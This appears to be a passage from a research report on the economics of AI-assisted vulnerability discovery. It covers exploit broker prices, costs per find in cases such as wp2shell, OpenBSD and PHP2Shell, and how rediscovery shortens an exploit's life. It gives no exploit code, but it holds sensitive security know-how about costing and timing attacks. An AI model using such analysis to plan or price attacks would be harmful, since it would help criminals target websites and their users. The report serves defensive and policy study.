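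A thief's price is a poor guide to a fair price. Williams had not paid to develop the tools, so he could profit at almost any price. He could hardly ask for competing offers or sue a buyer who refused to pay. He also chose which products to sell, and his lawyer told the court that he picked those he thought least likely to cause harm. All of this would tend to lower the price.

One contract nevertheless seems to have matched a public offer. The court document says its $2 million price was consistent with a bounty the broker advertised in September 2023. This counts against the compilation's rule that brokers pay 30 to 70 per cent of their advertised maximums, and the compilation gives little evidence for that rule. But Williams may never have received the full $2 million, so the match doesn't prove that Operation Zero paid its list price.

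Operation Zero resold some of the tools to at least one other user. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold. Operation Zero's earnings from these resales are unknown, but they would be better evidence of the tools' market value than its payments to Williams.

### The argument from rising prices

In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek uses broker prices to argue that AI is not turning the discovery of flaws into a commodity. He reasons that prices would have fallen if cheap discovery had greatly increased the supply of valuable exploits, but the highest offer rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and to between $7 million and $9 million now. Vlcek works for AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding flaws and would benefit if buyers accepted his argument.

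Vlcek accepts that AI has made shallow flaws cheap to find and has removed most of the value of reproducing flaws that are already public. But he argues that the rare flaws known to only one party could sell for even higher prices, because when everyone asks the same model the same question, they all get the same flaws, and those soon stop being exclusive.

That is plausible, but the prices he cites don't show it. They come from two brokers and are for three different products: an iPhone exploit in 2016, an Android exploit in 2019 and, at the top of the current range, an attack through text messages. All three are maximum offers, so they could rise without any increase in what brokers pay.

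The timing of the rise is a bigger problem, because almost all of it came before AI systems could find serious flaws cheaply. According to the compilation, Crowdfense was already offering $9 million in 2024, and its prices for iPhone, Android, Chrome and Safari exploits were the same in early 2026 as two years earlier. The flat prices since then could mean that AI had little effect on supply, that rising demand absorbed the extra supply, or that Crowdfense had not updated its list. Operation Zero claimed in 2023 that its rivals' lists were out of date, because they already paid more than they advertised for the best exploits.

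Stronger defences can also raise the price of a complete phone exploit while individual flaws get cheaper. Suppose an exploit once required three flaws at $500,000 each, or $1.5 million in total. The phone's maker then adds new defences, and an attacker now needs eight flaws. If AI lowers the price of each flaw to $300,000, the complete exploit costs $2.4 million, which is 60 per cent more than before, even though each flaw costs 40 per cent less. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) similarly attributes rising prices to stronger defences and notes that oversupply can lower prices, as it seems to have done for iPhone exploits in 2019.

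If AI were making the discovery of exploits a commodity, the number sold should rise and the price of each should fall, at least where defences and demand had not changed. A proper test would track the number sold and the prices buyers actually paid for comparable exploits over time, but no broker publishes those figures.

Vlcek also treats broker prices as a very conservative estimate of the damage defenders should expect, reasoning that a rational buyer who pays $9 million must hope to extract more. But a government may be paying for intelligence about a few people, and the price it will pay doesn't measure their losses in dollars. Crowdfense's prices also rank potential damage poorly. Crowdfense offers at most $100,000 for an exploit of a Cisco or Fortinet firewall and 50 to 70 times as much for an iPhone exploit, yet TrendAI reports that spies have used a single exploit of this kind of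 network equipment against hundreds of victims worldwide.

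## What it costs to find a vulnerability with AI

The cost of finding a flaw is separate from the bounty or broker offer a finder might receive for it. The costs that companies published in 2026 range from about $4 to about $20,000. Better models and easier targets explain part of that range. Much of the rest arises because some figures cover one successful run and others cover a whole search.

### The cost per confirmed find

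An AI search usually consists of many runs. In each one, an agent studies part of a program and either gives up or reports a candidate, a flaw that may or may not be real. Somebody then has to check the candidates. On average,

cost per confirmed find = *c* / *p* + *k* / *q*

where *c* is the cost of one run, *p* is the chance that a run finds a real flaw, *k* is the cost of checking one candidate and *q* is the share of candidates that prove real. The second term is the same as the whole bill for checking divided by the number of real flaws.

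Suppose each run costs $20 and one run in 1,000 finds a serious flaw. The runs then cost $20,000 per flaw found, on average. If 1,000 runs produce 50 candidates, one of them real, and each candidate takes an hour to check at $100 an hour, checking adds $5,000. The total is $25,000, so quoting only the $20 cost of the successful run understates the cost of the find by a factor of 1,250.

At those odds, a searcher has a 37 per cent chance of finding nothing in 1,000 runs, and needs about 3,000 runs, costing $60,000, for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one vulnerability.

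The cost of checking candidate flaws can change which model is cheaper. Hacktron, which sells scanning that runs without a human operator, argues in *Why Mythos doesn't matter (for us)* that a small model with a 50 per cent chance of finding a flaw is a better buy than a large one with a 90 per cent chance if the small one costs a tenth as much. If the large model costs $100 a run and the small one $10, they cost $111 and $20 per find. But suppose every run also produces five candidates that each take an hour to check, at $100 an hour. The small model needs an average of two runs per find, so its total rises to $1,020, while the large model's rises to $667.

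Repeating a cheap run also helps only if the model has some chance of finding the flaw, meaning *p* is greater than zero.

### wp2shell

The best-known of the cheap finds is the WordPress exploit, and its $25 cost is a share of a subscription price. Kues had a $200-a-month subscription to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and the search used half of one week's allowance. A week costs about $50, so half is about $25. Somebody who subscribed only for this search would have paid $200. The same computing might also cost a different amount for a customer who pays by use.

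Kues chose WordPress for its importance. Most estimates put the number of WordPress sites above 500 million, and he considered the program one of the most hardened targets there is. He adapted a prompt that OpenAI had published for a mathematical problem, gave the model a copy of the source code and asked it to use four agents for at least six hours. He also specified that an attack had to work on a typical live site, because in his experience models otherwise invent conditions that an attacker could never create. That instruction was meant to raise *q* in the formula.

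The model first reported a flaw that let an anonymous visitor read a site's database. Kues did not quite believe it, so he set up a fresh site and asked the model to steal the administrator's email address. It did so within minutes. He then asked whether the flaw could lead to full control of the site. About four hours later the model had a working exploit chain, bringing the total computing time to just over ten hours. Kues spent the next day working out what the model had done and writing a report for WordPress.

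If that day was eight hours at $100 an hour, finding the vulnerability cost $825, of which computing was 3 per cent. This total leaves out the time he spent preparing the search and the experience he drew on to word the request.

The $500,000 in the comparison appears in the title of Kues's article, which names no broker. After applying the illustrative discounts from the discussion of brokers, a seller could expect about $181,000, or about 220 times the $825. The ratio between the headline figures is 20,000.

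A comparison with human labour better shows what the model contributed. According to *A $500K Exploit, Found for $25. Then Weaponized in 72 Hours* (2026), a newsletter from the security vendor Pixee, Searchlight Cyber estimates that a human researcher would have needed weeks to months. Four 40-hour weeks at the same wage would cost $16,000, about 19 times as much as Kues's search and the day that followed. Kues is certain that nobody could have found and completed the chain in ten hours without AI.

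None of these ratios includes the chance of success. Kues reports one search and one find. Even taken at face value, that result is compatible with a success rate as low as 2.5 per cent, which at $25 a search would mean $1,000 of computing per find. The real uncertainty is larger because most failures aren't published. If 100 researchers had each spent $25 on some hardened program that week and only Kues had found anything, the computing cost of a find would have been $2,500. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) warns that criminals can repeat a "$25 experiment", but one success doesn't show how many times they would have to repeat it to find a vulnerability.

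Neither Kues nor his employer, Searchlight Cyber, reports any payment for the flaw. The company contrasts his disclosure to WordPress with "a payday". But it benefited in other ways. It sells a service that warns customers about weaknesses in their systems, and those customers heard about the flaw two days before everyone else. It has also used the discovery in its marketing ever since. Those returns may be worth more than a bounty, but outsiders can't put a figure on them.

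Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) confirms that WordPress released its patch on 17 July 2026 and forced automatic updates. Within hours, others published code demonstrating the exploit, and by 19 July there were reports of mass attacks. Pixee cites the security company watchTowr, whose decoy sites recorded tens of thousands of attempts. These attackers could work from the patch or the public code, so they had no discovery cost to recover. The $25 matters only to someone who wanted the exploit while it was still secret.

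### One run or a thousand

In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used in firewalls. The flaw let a remote attacker crash the machine. The whole search took 1,000 runs and cost less than $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody can know beforehand which run will succeed.

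The search also produced several dozen other finds. If there were 40 in all, each cost less than $500 on average. The right figure depends on the purpose of the search. A maintainer who wants to fix everything can divide the total by 40, but an attacker who wants to crash OpenBSD machines may be able to use only one of the finds, so that one costs the full $20,000. An attacker who wanted control of the machines would have found nothing useful, because the crash was the most serious flaw the search found.

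Carlini and colleagues had already taken steps to reduce the cost. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw. Agents then searched the files, one agent per file, starting with the highest rated. A final agent reviewed the reports and discarded those that were technically correct but unimportant. Someone searching without such a system would probably have needed more runs.

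Xiao and colleagues scanned 2,849 smart contracts and found two vulnerabilities. The computing cost, which also includes the scans that found nothing, was $1,738 per vulnerability. That is 70 times the wp2shell figure, for flaws worth far less.

### Twenty dollars a plugin flaw

WordPress sites commonly add *plugins*, extra programs from outside developers. Researchers from the security companies TrendAI and CHT Security built an AI system in three days, then searched plugins with it for three more days. They found more than 300 critical flaws at an average cost of about $20 each, according to Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality*.

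This figure is an average over a campaign of 95 tasks, so it is a better measure than the price of one lucky run. It implies a total of roughly $6,000. The figure is low partly because the targets were WordPress plugins. There are more than a million of them, many written by a single volunteer, so *p* is high. Steven Yu, one of the TrendAI researchers, cautioned that the figure "depends heavily on the security of the codebase" and might not hold elsewhere. He still believes that any motivated attacker with a credit card could already do the same.

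Yu's team also spent 30 to 60 minutes checking each flaw by hand. At $100 an hour, that adds $50 to $100 and brings the cost of a confirmed flaw to $70 to $120, mostly wages. Checking 300 flaws at that pace takes one person about four to eight weeks, compared with three days for the scan. Yu calls human review the main bottleneck.

Automatic checks reduced the cost of human review. The system tested each candidate flaw on a running copy of the plugin, which removed more than 80 per cent of the false ones. Suppose the agents had produced 300 real flaws and 600 false candidates. If people checked all 900, at 45 minutes each and $100 an hour, the review would cost $225 per real flaw. If the automatic test first removed 480 of the false candidates, people would check only 420 and the cost would fall to $105.

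### Checking at scale

The amount of human checking a search needs depends largely on the kind of flaw. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. Standard tools detect these errors as the program runs, so a candidate they flag is almost certainly real. The team sent Mozilla 112 Firefox flaws that an earlier model had found, and all of them proved real. No such tool exists for logic errors, such as a login page that admits the wrong person, because the program does nothing forbidden in itself.

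A real flaw may still be unimportant, and judging that takes time too. Anthropic hired security professionals to validate reports before it sent them to maintainers. Carlini and colleagues found that these reviewers gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of the first 198 reports. But at an hour per report and $100 an hour, each further thousand reports would cost $100,000 to review, five times the cost of the whole OpenBSD search. Anthropic had thousands of reports waiting, and the team said it might eventually have to relax the requirement for human review.

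Some companies report much less work per flaw. Theori, which sells an AI scanner, says that one critical flaw in the programming language Python took under 45 minutes of human work to find, check and fix. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems with Mythos Preview, 400 of them serious, and considers the rate of false alarms better than that of human testers. At 45 minutes each, 2,000 flaws would still take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of one person's work.

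Costs were split similarly in Hacktron's own research, in which a researcher used an AI agent to find two flaws in oauth2-proxy, a program that handles logins. Hacktron puts the cost at about $200 in computing plus one to two days of professional work. At $100 an hour, the work would cost four to eight times as much as the computing.

### Twenty-one flaws for $1,000

FFmpeg is a free library that many video services and browsers use to process video, and testers have searched it for flaws for two decades. Carlini and colleagues spent about $10,000 on several hundred runs and found a 16-year-old flaw along with several other important ones. Soon after, the security company depthfirst announced in *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg* that its agent had found 21 more for about $1,000, or about $48 each.

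depthfirst, which sells the agent, presents this as a tenth of Anthropic's cost. The comparison is between two totals, however, and Anthropic has not said how many FFmpeg flaws its $10,000 bought. If the answer is 210, the cost per flaw was the same. The flaws may also differ in severity. The one that Carlini and colleagues describe in detail is hard to turn into an exploit, while depthfirst showed that one of its own could let an attacker redirect the program.

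depthfirst's agent confirmed each flaw with an input that reproduces it, so false candidates probably added little to the cost. But the company gives no figure for staff time, and the $1,000 leaves out work done by other people. AI Central, a newsletter, points out that FFmpeg's volunteers still have to check and repair whatever the agents find, and that their work has not become comparably cheaper.

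The table puts the figures side by side. All are for computing alone, and all come from the organisation that did the search.

| Search | Computing cost | What it is divided by | Cost per find |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPress core (Kues) | about $25 | One successful search | $25 |
| OpenBSD (Carlini and colleagues) | under $50 | The one run that found the worst flaw | under $50 |
| OpenBSD, whole search | under $20,000 | The worst flaw only | under $20,000 |
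| OpenBSD, whole search | under $20,000 | All finds, if there were 40 | under $500 |
| WordPress plugins (Help Net Security) | about $6,000 | More than 300 flaws | about $20 |
| FFmpeg (depthfirst) | about $1,000 | 21 flaws | about $48 |

The three OpenBSD rows describe the same search. If that search cost close to its stated limit, the highest figure is at least 400 times the lowest.

### The same V8 flaw at $350, $43 and $4

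*The falling cost of a hack*, from Theori's Xint brand, tested seven generally available models on finding the same critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The best model of eight months earlier ran for 25 hours at a cost of $350 without finding it. In July 2026 a model found the flaw for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

Every model was tested on the same flaw, so the differences in results can't come from some models having an easier target. Xint also says that the flaw was not in the models' training data, which would rule out simple recall. The test is therefore decent evidence that generally available models quickly got better at finding this kind of flaw. The change from failure to success is more informative than the later fall in price. The $350 was not the cost of finding the flaw, because an older model that could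 not recognise it would have failed however much was spent.

The tenfold fall in cost from July to September is less certain. An agent that happens to look in the right place early costs less to run, so measuring the trend reliably would take many runs of each model on many flaws. Xint also sells AI scanning, which gives it a commercial reason to publicize one flaw whose cost fell sharply rather than an average over fifty flaws.

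The $4.24 also understates the cost of finding an unknown critical flaw in V8. Xint knew that the code contained a flaw and could tell at once whether a model had found it, but someone searching for an unknown flaw has neither advantage. Suppose one in 500 similar pieces of code contains such a flaw. Searching all 500 would cost more than $2,120 (500 × $4.24), because a successful agent stops after 13 minutes while an unsuccessful one keeps looking. If the searcher abandons each unsuccessful search at $50, the 499 failures cost $24,950, plus the cost of checking false candidates.

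In April, several groups reported that freely available models could also find the flaws that had made Mythos Preview famous. Xint's *The Frontier Isn’t the Model* raised a related objection, that these findings "did not reflect real world conditions". The same objection could be made if anyone treats the result of a trial on one piece of code with a known flaw as the cost of a search.

Past finds don't determine the cost of the next one either. Fixing the easy flaws lowers *p* for the same model, while a better model raises it again. In November 2026, after Kues's discovery had drawn much attention, Xint reported another flaw that let an anonymous attacker take over a WordPress site, this time during an update.

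### From a flaw to a working exploit

A flaw that is cheap to find can still be valuable. If wp2shell had cost $25,000 to find, it would have given access to the same websites and been just as useful to a buyer. Low discovery costs reduce the value of a secret flaw mainly by making it more likely that someone else will find it too.

Discovery is only part of the cost of an attack. The attacker next needs a working exploit, and estimates of that cost vary even more than estimates of the cost of discovery. Quantro Security's *The $3 Exploit* (2026), a press release from another vendor, gives a median of $2.83. Quantro's agents started from 3,029 vulnerabilities that were already public and produced verified exploits for 2,183 of them, or 72 per cent. The median doesn't show how expensive the most expensive cases were, and the cost of the failures also has to be counted. If each of the 846 failures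 had cost $20, they would add almost $8 to the average cost of a verified exploit.

Harder targets cost far more. Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* describes how a researcher used Claude Opus to attack the outdated copy of Chrome inside the chat program Discord, starting from flaws that Google had already patched. The work took a week, $2,283 in computing and about 20 hours of a person's time getting the model out of dead ends. If that time is valued at $100 an hour, the total is $4,283, about 1,500 times Quantro's median.

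A stronger model, Mythos Preview, wrote two complicated exploits for known Linux flaws without human help, one for under $1,000 and the other for under $2,000. Carlini and colleagues chose these two as the best illustrations from 40 attempts, more than half of which succeeded. Someone who also paid for the other attempts would have a higher average cost.

ExploitBench, which starts from known V8 flaws, shows how misleading the cost per attempt can be. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that 122 attempts by Mythos Preview cost $36,428, or $299 each, while 123 by GPT-5.5 cost about $3,075, or $25 each. But Mythos Preview reached the highest level, where it could run any command, on 21 of the 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 did so on only two. Dividing the total costs by those successes gives about $1,700 for Mythos Preview and $1,500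 for GPT-5.5, which removes most of the twelvefold difference. These figures are rough because the successes may include runs with human hints that the costs do not cover.

Sometimes a searcher finds a flaw but cannot turn it into a working exploit within budget. Mythos Preview found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but Carlini and colleagues report that several thousand scans produced no working remote exploit because Linux has several layers of defence. The model also failed to exploit a flaw it had found in software that keeps cloud customers isolated from one another. In a later test, Anthropic gave the model 21 patches for the core of Windows, and it turned eight of them into complete exploits.

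### Upkeep, delivery and getting paid

An exploit that works once in a laboratory may fail on a machine with different settings, or stop working after an update unrelated to the flaw. Ellis draws on the view of Mark Dowd, a veteran exploit developer, that an exploit loses value over time if its owner cannot maintain it, and concludes that some are not worth developing. Customers do pay for this maintenance, and the monthly support fee in one of Williams's contracts was 400 times the wp2shell computing bill.

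The attacker also has to reach the victim. Hacktron's exploit would have needed a separate flaw in Discord's website to deliver it, and the researcher left that problem unsolved. The attacker may also need further steps after getting in. wp2shell runs the attacker's code inside WordPress, but on a well-defended server that code can do little until the attacker gains control of the machine. According to Calif's *The WordPress Chain Massacre*, writing those further steps would usually take a skilled person a few weeks. Calif's researchers did it in under an hour with an OpenAI coding agent, so AI is reducing some of these later costs too.

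AI helps less with the last step, turning access into money, which still depends on buyers, money mules or victims who agree to pay. Ellis lists the means of making money from access among the main factors in what a flaw is worth to a particular buyer, along with the risk that using an exploit will expose it.

Suppose an attacker spends $1,000 finding a flaw, $4,000 writing the exploit, $30,000 maintaining it for three months, and $10,000 delivering it and collecting the money. Discovery is about 2 per cent of the $45,000 total, so a better model that cuts the cost of discovery by 90 per cent saves the attacker $900. The same improvement matters much more when an exploit needs no upkeep and pays out at once, as with a smart contract, because discovery can then be nearly the whole cost.

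## How rediscovery shortens an exploit's useful life

An attacker who pays to develop and maintain an exploit needs it to work long enough to recover the money. How long it works depends mostly on who else knows about the flaw. d'Antoine (2026) writes in *Introducing the Half-Day* that a zero-day has always been valuable because of an assumption that only the supplier and the customer know it exists. If the software's maker finds out, it can write a patch, and a target that finds out can take precautions.

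Earlier deals suggest that most of an exploit's price is for secrecy. Miller's PowerPoint sale collapsed once he learned that Microsoft had patched the flaw. Toropov charged about three times as much for exclusive rights to his Flash exploits, so about two thirds of the exclusive price was for keeping them from other buyers. Most of the remaining third depended on Adobe not knowing about the flaws.

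An exploit can keep some of its value after disclosure. d'Antoine notes that the software's maker may never patch the version a target runs, or may not write a patch at all, and the holder can then keep using the exploit at higher risk.

### An asset that may fail on any day

The holder of a secret exploit can lose it in several ways. The software's maker may fix the faulty code, sometimes without realising that anyone could exploit it. A victim may detect an attack. Someone else may independently find the vulnerability (*rediscovery*) and report it.

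A simple formula puts a value on an asset of this kind. Suppose an exploit brings its holder a steady benefit of *v* dollars a year while it works, and the risk of losing it is the same every day. Let *L* be the yearly loss rate, which is 1 divided by the average life in years. Let *r* be the discount rate, the yearly return the holder could earn on the same money elsewhere. If the exploit is worth *W*, holding it costs *r* × *W* a year in forgone returns and *L* × *W* a year in expected losses. At a fair price the benefit exactly covers both:

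*v* = *r* × *W* + *L* × *W*

and therefore

*W* = *v* / (*r* + *L*)

The table applies this to a benefit of $100,000 a year and a discount rate of 5 per cent.

| Average life | Loss rate *L* | Chance of lasting a year | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0 | 100% | $2,000,000 |
| 6.9 years | 0.145 | 87% | $513,000 |
| 1 year | 1 | 37% | $95,000 |
| 3 months | 4 | 2% | $25,000 |

A loss rate of 4 means a holder who replaced each lost exploit immediately would lose four a year on average. Cutting the average life from 6.9 years to three months lowers the value by 95 per cent, from $513,000 to $25,000. The discount rate matters much less. Doubling it to 10 per cent lowers the $513,000 by about a fifth and the $25,000 by about 1 per cent.

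Payment by instalments protects buyers from only a small part of this loss. A contract might pay half the price at once and a quarter after each of the next two months, as long as the exploit still works. The seller can then expect 99 per cent of the agreed price if the average life is 6.9 years, and 81 per cent if it is three months, even though the shorter life makes the exploit worth only a twentieth as much to the buyer. A buyer who expects short lives therefore also has to offer a lower price.

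### Where the formula breaks down

The loss rate probably varies between exploits. Suppose half of a collection has an average life of one month and the other half 13.7 years. The overall average is still 6.9 years, but the average value is $411,000, because each exploit in the short-lived half is worth only about $8,000. The rate can also change over time. If a new AI model makes a kind of flaw easy to find, everyone holding an exploit for that kind of flaw faces a higher risk of losing it from the day the model is released.

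The formula also assumes that a lost exploit is worth nothing. If it were still worth $10,000 as an n-day, the three-month exploit would be worth about $35,000 instead of $25,000, while the 6.9-year exploit would gain less than 2 per cent. A lost exploit can also have negative value. Ellis points out that a detected exploit may reveal who was using it and help defenders recognise similar tools.

The benefit may not be steady either. A thief who can empty a smart contract in one transaction needs the flaw to stay secret only until then. In other cases the attacker can choose between quiet use and heavy use, and heavy use makes detection more likely. Suppose quiet use earns $100,000 a year and lasts 6.9 years on average, while heavy use earns $1 million a year but lasts three months on average. Quiet use is worth $513,000 and heavy use $247,000, so the attacker does better with quiet use. Now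 suppose rediscovery alone would end the exploit after three months on average. Quiet use is then worth $24,000 and heavy use $124,000, so an attacker who expects rediscovery has good reason to attack quickly and widely.

Exploit chains are especially exposed to rediscovery because a patch for any one component can break the whole chain. According to Ellis, Mark Dowd counted about five components in a full iPhone attack in 2015 and about ten in 2019. If each component is lost to rediscovery at a rate of 6 per cent a year, a five-component chain lasts 3.3 years on average and a ten-component chain 1.7 years, not counting other causes of loss. The holder can replace a broken component, but Ellis estimates that for the hardest targets, upkeep costs more than discovery and development combined within 12 to 18 months.

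### Measurements from before AI

Most estimates of the loss rate go back to two studies from 2017, when people did nearly all the searching for flaws. One of them, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by the American research institute RAND, examined a small private collection of exploits. By Ellis's account, it found that outsiders rediscovered 5.76 per cent of the flaws per year, and less than 1 per cent within 90 days. It also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years.

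Ellis calls the 6.9 years a median, while other accounts call it an average. If it is a median and the loss rate is constant, the average is almost ten years, because a few exploits last a very long time. The exploit in the table would then be worth about $665,000 instead of $513,000.

In a study for the Belfer Center, Herr, Schneier and Morris used public vulnerability records and found higher rediscovery rates. Ellis gives their overall rate as 12.7 per cent, ranging from 10.8 per cent for Chrome to 21.9 per cent for Android. He also cites two older studies, which found rates of 4.6 per cent for Chrome in 2013 and 9 per cent for immature software in 2005.

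The 2017 studies' results differ partly because they are based on different flaws. A private collection consists of flaws that somebody thought worth keeping, and those still in it after several years are probably hard to find. Public records also include flaws that are easy to find, in programs that many people are testing at the same time. Both methods miss a rediscovery if the second attacker keeps quiet, because it won't appear in public records and the first holder won't know about it.

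The gap may also be smaller than it looks. Ellis describes the rates from public records as yearly, but also says just over 60 per cent of the rediscoveries happened within a year. If so, about 8 per cent of the flaws were rediscovered in their first year, which is not far above RAND's figure.

If RAND's two figures describe the same exploits, rediscovery accounted for roughly 6 percentage points of a total loss rate of 14.5 per cent a year, so it was apparently not the main reason that exploits stopped working. Doubling the rediscovery rate would raise the total to 20.5 per cent and lower the value of the exploit in the table from $513,000 to $392,000. A tenfold increase would lower the value to $136,000. Rediscovery would have to become about 65 times as frequent to reduce the average life to three months.

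These rates also affect policy, because the United States government has a formal process for deciding whether to keep a flaw secret or tell the maker. Ellis thinks a rediscovery rate near 1 per cent favours secrecy, a rate near 22 per cent favours disclosure, and AI is weakening the case for secrecy. He argues that rediscovery is rising by citing one study that found 140 zero-days in the software of connected devices and another that reproduced known flaws for $2.77 each. These studies are evidence of cheaper and more plentiful finds, but they don't show how often two searchers find the same flaw.

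### PHP2Shell

A more direct example of rediscovery came in the second half of 2026 and involved PHP, the programming language that WordPress and many other web programs are written in. In October, PHP's *News Archive* (2026) announced patches for two critical flaws that could let an anonymous visitor run code on a web server. Researchers call them PHP2Shell. Almost every version of PHP released in more than a decade had at least one of the flaws.

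Two security companies, Calif and Google's subsidiary Wiz, had found the flaws separately with the help of AI. OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026) gives both companies' timelines. Calif began work after OpenAI invited it on 30 July to join a programme for securing open-source software. Its researcher Ryan Austin found several possible attacks on 1 August, and the company reported the first flaw on 11 August. Wiz found its first flaw on 19 August and reported it on 24 August.

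Other accounts give different dates. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), which follows OpenAI's version, dates Calif's find to 11 August and says that OpenAI's researchers found the flaw the same day. UA.News' *AI finds longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, relaying a report in TIME, dates Wiz's find to early August. In that account, the Wiz researcher Sagi Tzadik asked an agent to check whether a known WordPress weakness would work against Drupal, another program for running websites. After eight hours the agent reported that it would not, but that it had noticed a problem in PHP. Tzadik first took this for a mistake, which might explain the later date in Wiz's timeline. Calif and Wiz probably found the flaw between a few days and 18 days apart.

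The sources also disagree about whether both companies found the same flaw. OKDIARIO says they did, while Tom's Hardware says Wiz found an additional one. An attacker holding either flaw would have lost it anyway, because the October release fixed both. That release came 81 days after Calif's first find. An attacker who found the flaw on the same day as Calif and earned $100,000 a year from it would have made about $22,000 by the release, close to the table's figure for a three-month life. Some income might have continued after that, since the PHP project does not patch versions 8.1 and older.

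ConsumerAffairs' *Critical PHP flaws prompt urgent warning for website owners* reports that both companies used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although Wiz also used its own tool and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This was therefore not a case of different AI models arriving at the same answer. Within weeks of each other, the researchers found a way to exploit a problem that the PHP Foundation had known about since 2024. The foundation had found neither a way to exploit it nor a fix. Tzadik told WIRED that nobody had dealt with the problem because an attacker could not use it, "at least, not a human one", according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*.

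A third company found at least part of PHP2Shell in a single night. *The Hackening* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Dan Lorenc of the software company Chainguard, who heard on 16 October that serious news about PHP was coming. That night his team gave a leading AI model little more than an instruction to find bad vulnerabilities in PHP, and some of the results matched the original report. The tip helped because searchers have much more reason to keep looking when they know a program contains a serious flaw, so a rumour may now be enough for others to rediscover a secret exploit.

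Amazon recorded an attempt to use the exploit on 17 October, four days before the patch. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that it is unclear how the attacker got the information. It might have come from another rediscovery or from a leak, since many people were working on the fix by then. Details appeared on a public forum on 20 October.

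At RAND's 2017 rate, the chance that an outsider would find a particular flaw within 18 days is about 0.3 per cent, which makes PHP2Shell a striking coincidence. But one case can't establish a new rediscovery rate, and people noticed this one partly because of the coincidence. If researchers made 2,000 serious finds in a year, about six would have a second finder within 18 days even at the old rate. PHP was also an obvious target that summer, when the WordPress exploit wp2shell had drawn attention to web software.

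Google Threat Intelligence Group concludes in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI is measurably changing how quickly people discover and exploit vulnerabilities, and which kinds they discover. Faster discovery should make rediscovery more common, but much less so if people are searching different programs.

### Half-days and rare finds

d'Antoine, who works at the security firm Margin Research, argues that buyers should already treat many zero-days as a different product. Her term for it is the *half-day*. It is technically a zero-day, but it lies in software that AI systems search so heavily that a buyer must assume it will have a short life. Such a flaw is "halfway to n", in her words, before a researcher has even found it.

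Anthropic and OpenAI have hired many of the best offensive researchers, whose knowledge used to stay within separate firms, and d'Antoine argues that the companies' models train on the most popular targets. A customer may also hesitate to buy an exploit that its own AI tools might soon find. If a researcher found the flaw with someone else's tool, the tool's owner might also know about it. d'Antoine still thinks half-days have value, but she expects the market to swing quickly between shortage and surplus.

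Part of her evidence is a steep rise in the number of reported flaws in major operating systems and popular applications. The rise shows how much searching is going on, but it is weaker evidence that any particular flaw has a short life, because the additional reports could all be of different flaws.

Vlcek expects the most valuable flaws to stay exclusive. In his company's comparisons, different tools searching the same code produced lists of flaws that "barely overlap". He also describes a customer whose own system and several outside vendors each found flaws that the other had missed. He argues that as tools improve, they make new flaws discoverable, but only by a few searchers.

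He gives no figures for the overlap. His company, AISLE, also says it found six flaws in curl after systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had found none. This supports his view, although AISLE might have searched for longer. Finds made one after another are much weaker evidence, because once a maintainer has repaired the flaws the first team found, a second team searching the new version can only find different ones, even if its tool would have found all the earlier flaws.

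Vlcek and d'Antoine could both be right, Vlcek about any two tools and d'Antoine about the market for exploits in popular software, because an exploit's life depends on the number of searchers as well as on the overlap between any two of them. Suppose each other searcher has only a 5 per cent chance of finding a given flaw within a year. Two searchers' lists would then barely overlap. But with 14 other searchers, the chance that at least one finds the flaw within the year is 51 per cent. With 100, it is over 99 per cent, and the flaw's average life is about 71 days.

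This calculation assumes that the searchers are independent. If all 100 use the same model in the same way, they may behave almost like one searcher, and a flaw that the model misses could stay secret for years. Austin, who found the PHP flaws with models and tools available to anyone, warns that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts". Some flaws may therefore be found by few people, because finding them takes skill in using the model.

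### Data that could settle the question

The most useful experiment would give several independent teams the same version of a program on the same day and compare their finds before anyone repaired them. If one team found 50 flaws, another found 40 and ten were on both lists, the second team would have rediscovered 20 per cent of the first team's finds. Ecologists use the same kind of count to estimate the size of an animal population:

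total number = (first list × second list) / number on both lists

With lists of 50 and 40 flaws and 10 flaws on both, the estimate is 50 × 40 / 10, or 200 findable flaws. If only two flaws were on both lists, the rediscovery rate would be 4 per cent and the estimated total 1,000. The estimate would be too low if both teams tended to find the same easy flaws, which is likely when they use the same model. Researchers would therefore need to vary the model and the human team separately. They should also count exploitable flaws apart from trivial bugs, since a large overlap among trivial bugs would hardly affect an exploit's price.

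The October scan of smart contracts was a very small version of this experiment. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 found the same two flaws, a complete overlap, but two flaws are too few to estimate a rediscovery rate, and ordinary programs have far more places to look for flaws.

Bug bounty programmes could supply larger samples of rediscovered flaws. When two people report the same flaw, the programme has both dates, and its staff can often ask which tools each person used. If AI is making people more likely to find the same flaws, duplicate reports of serious flaws should become more common and arrive closer together, especially after the release of a new model. Staff would have to compare periods with equal numbers of active searchers, because more people looking would also produce more duplicates.

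Brokers and governments have the most direct evidence, since they can see how many of their secret exploits stop working each month. If exploits for heavily searched software began to fail much sooner while those for obscure software lasted as long as before, that would support the half-day. If the most expensive exploits for both kinds of software lasted as long as before, that would support Vlcek.

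### Thousands of finds at list price

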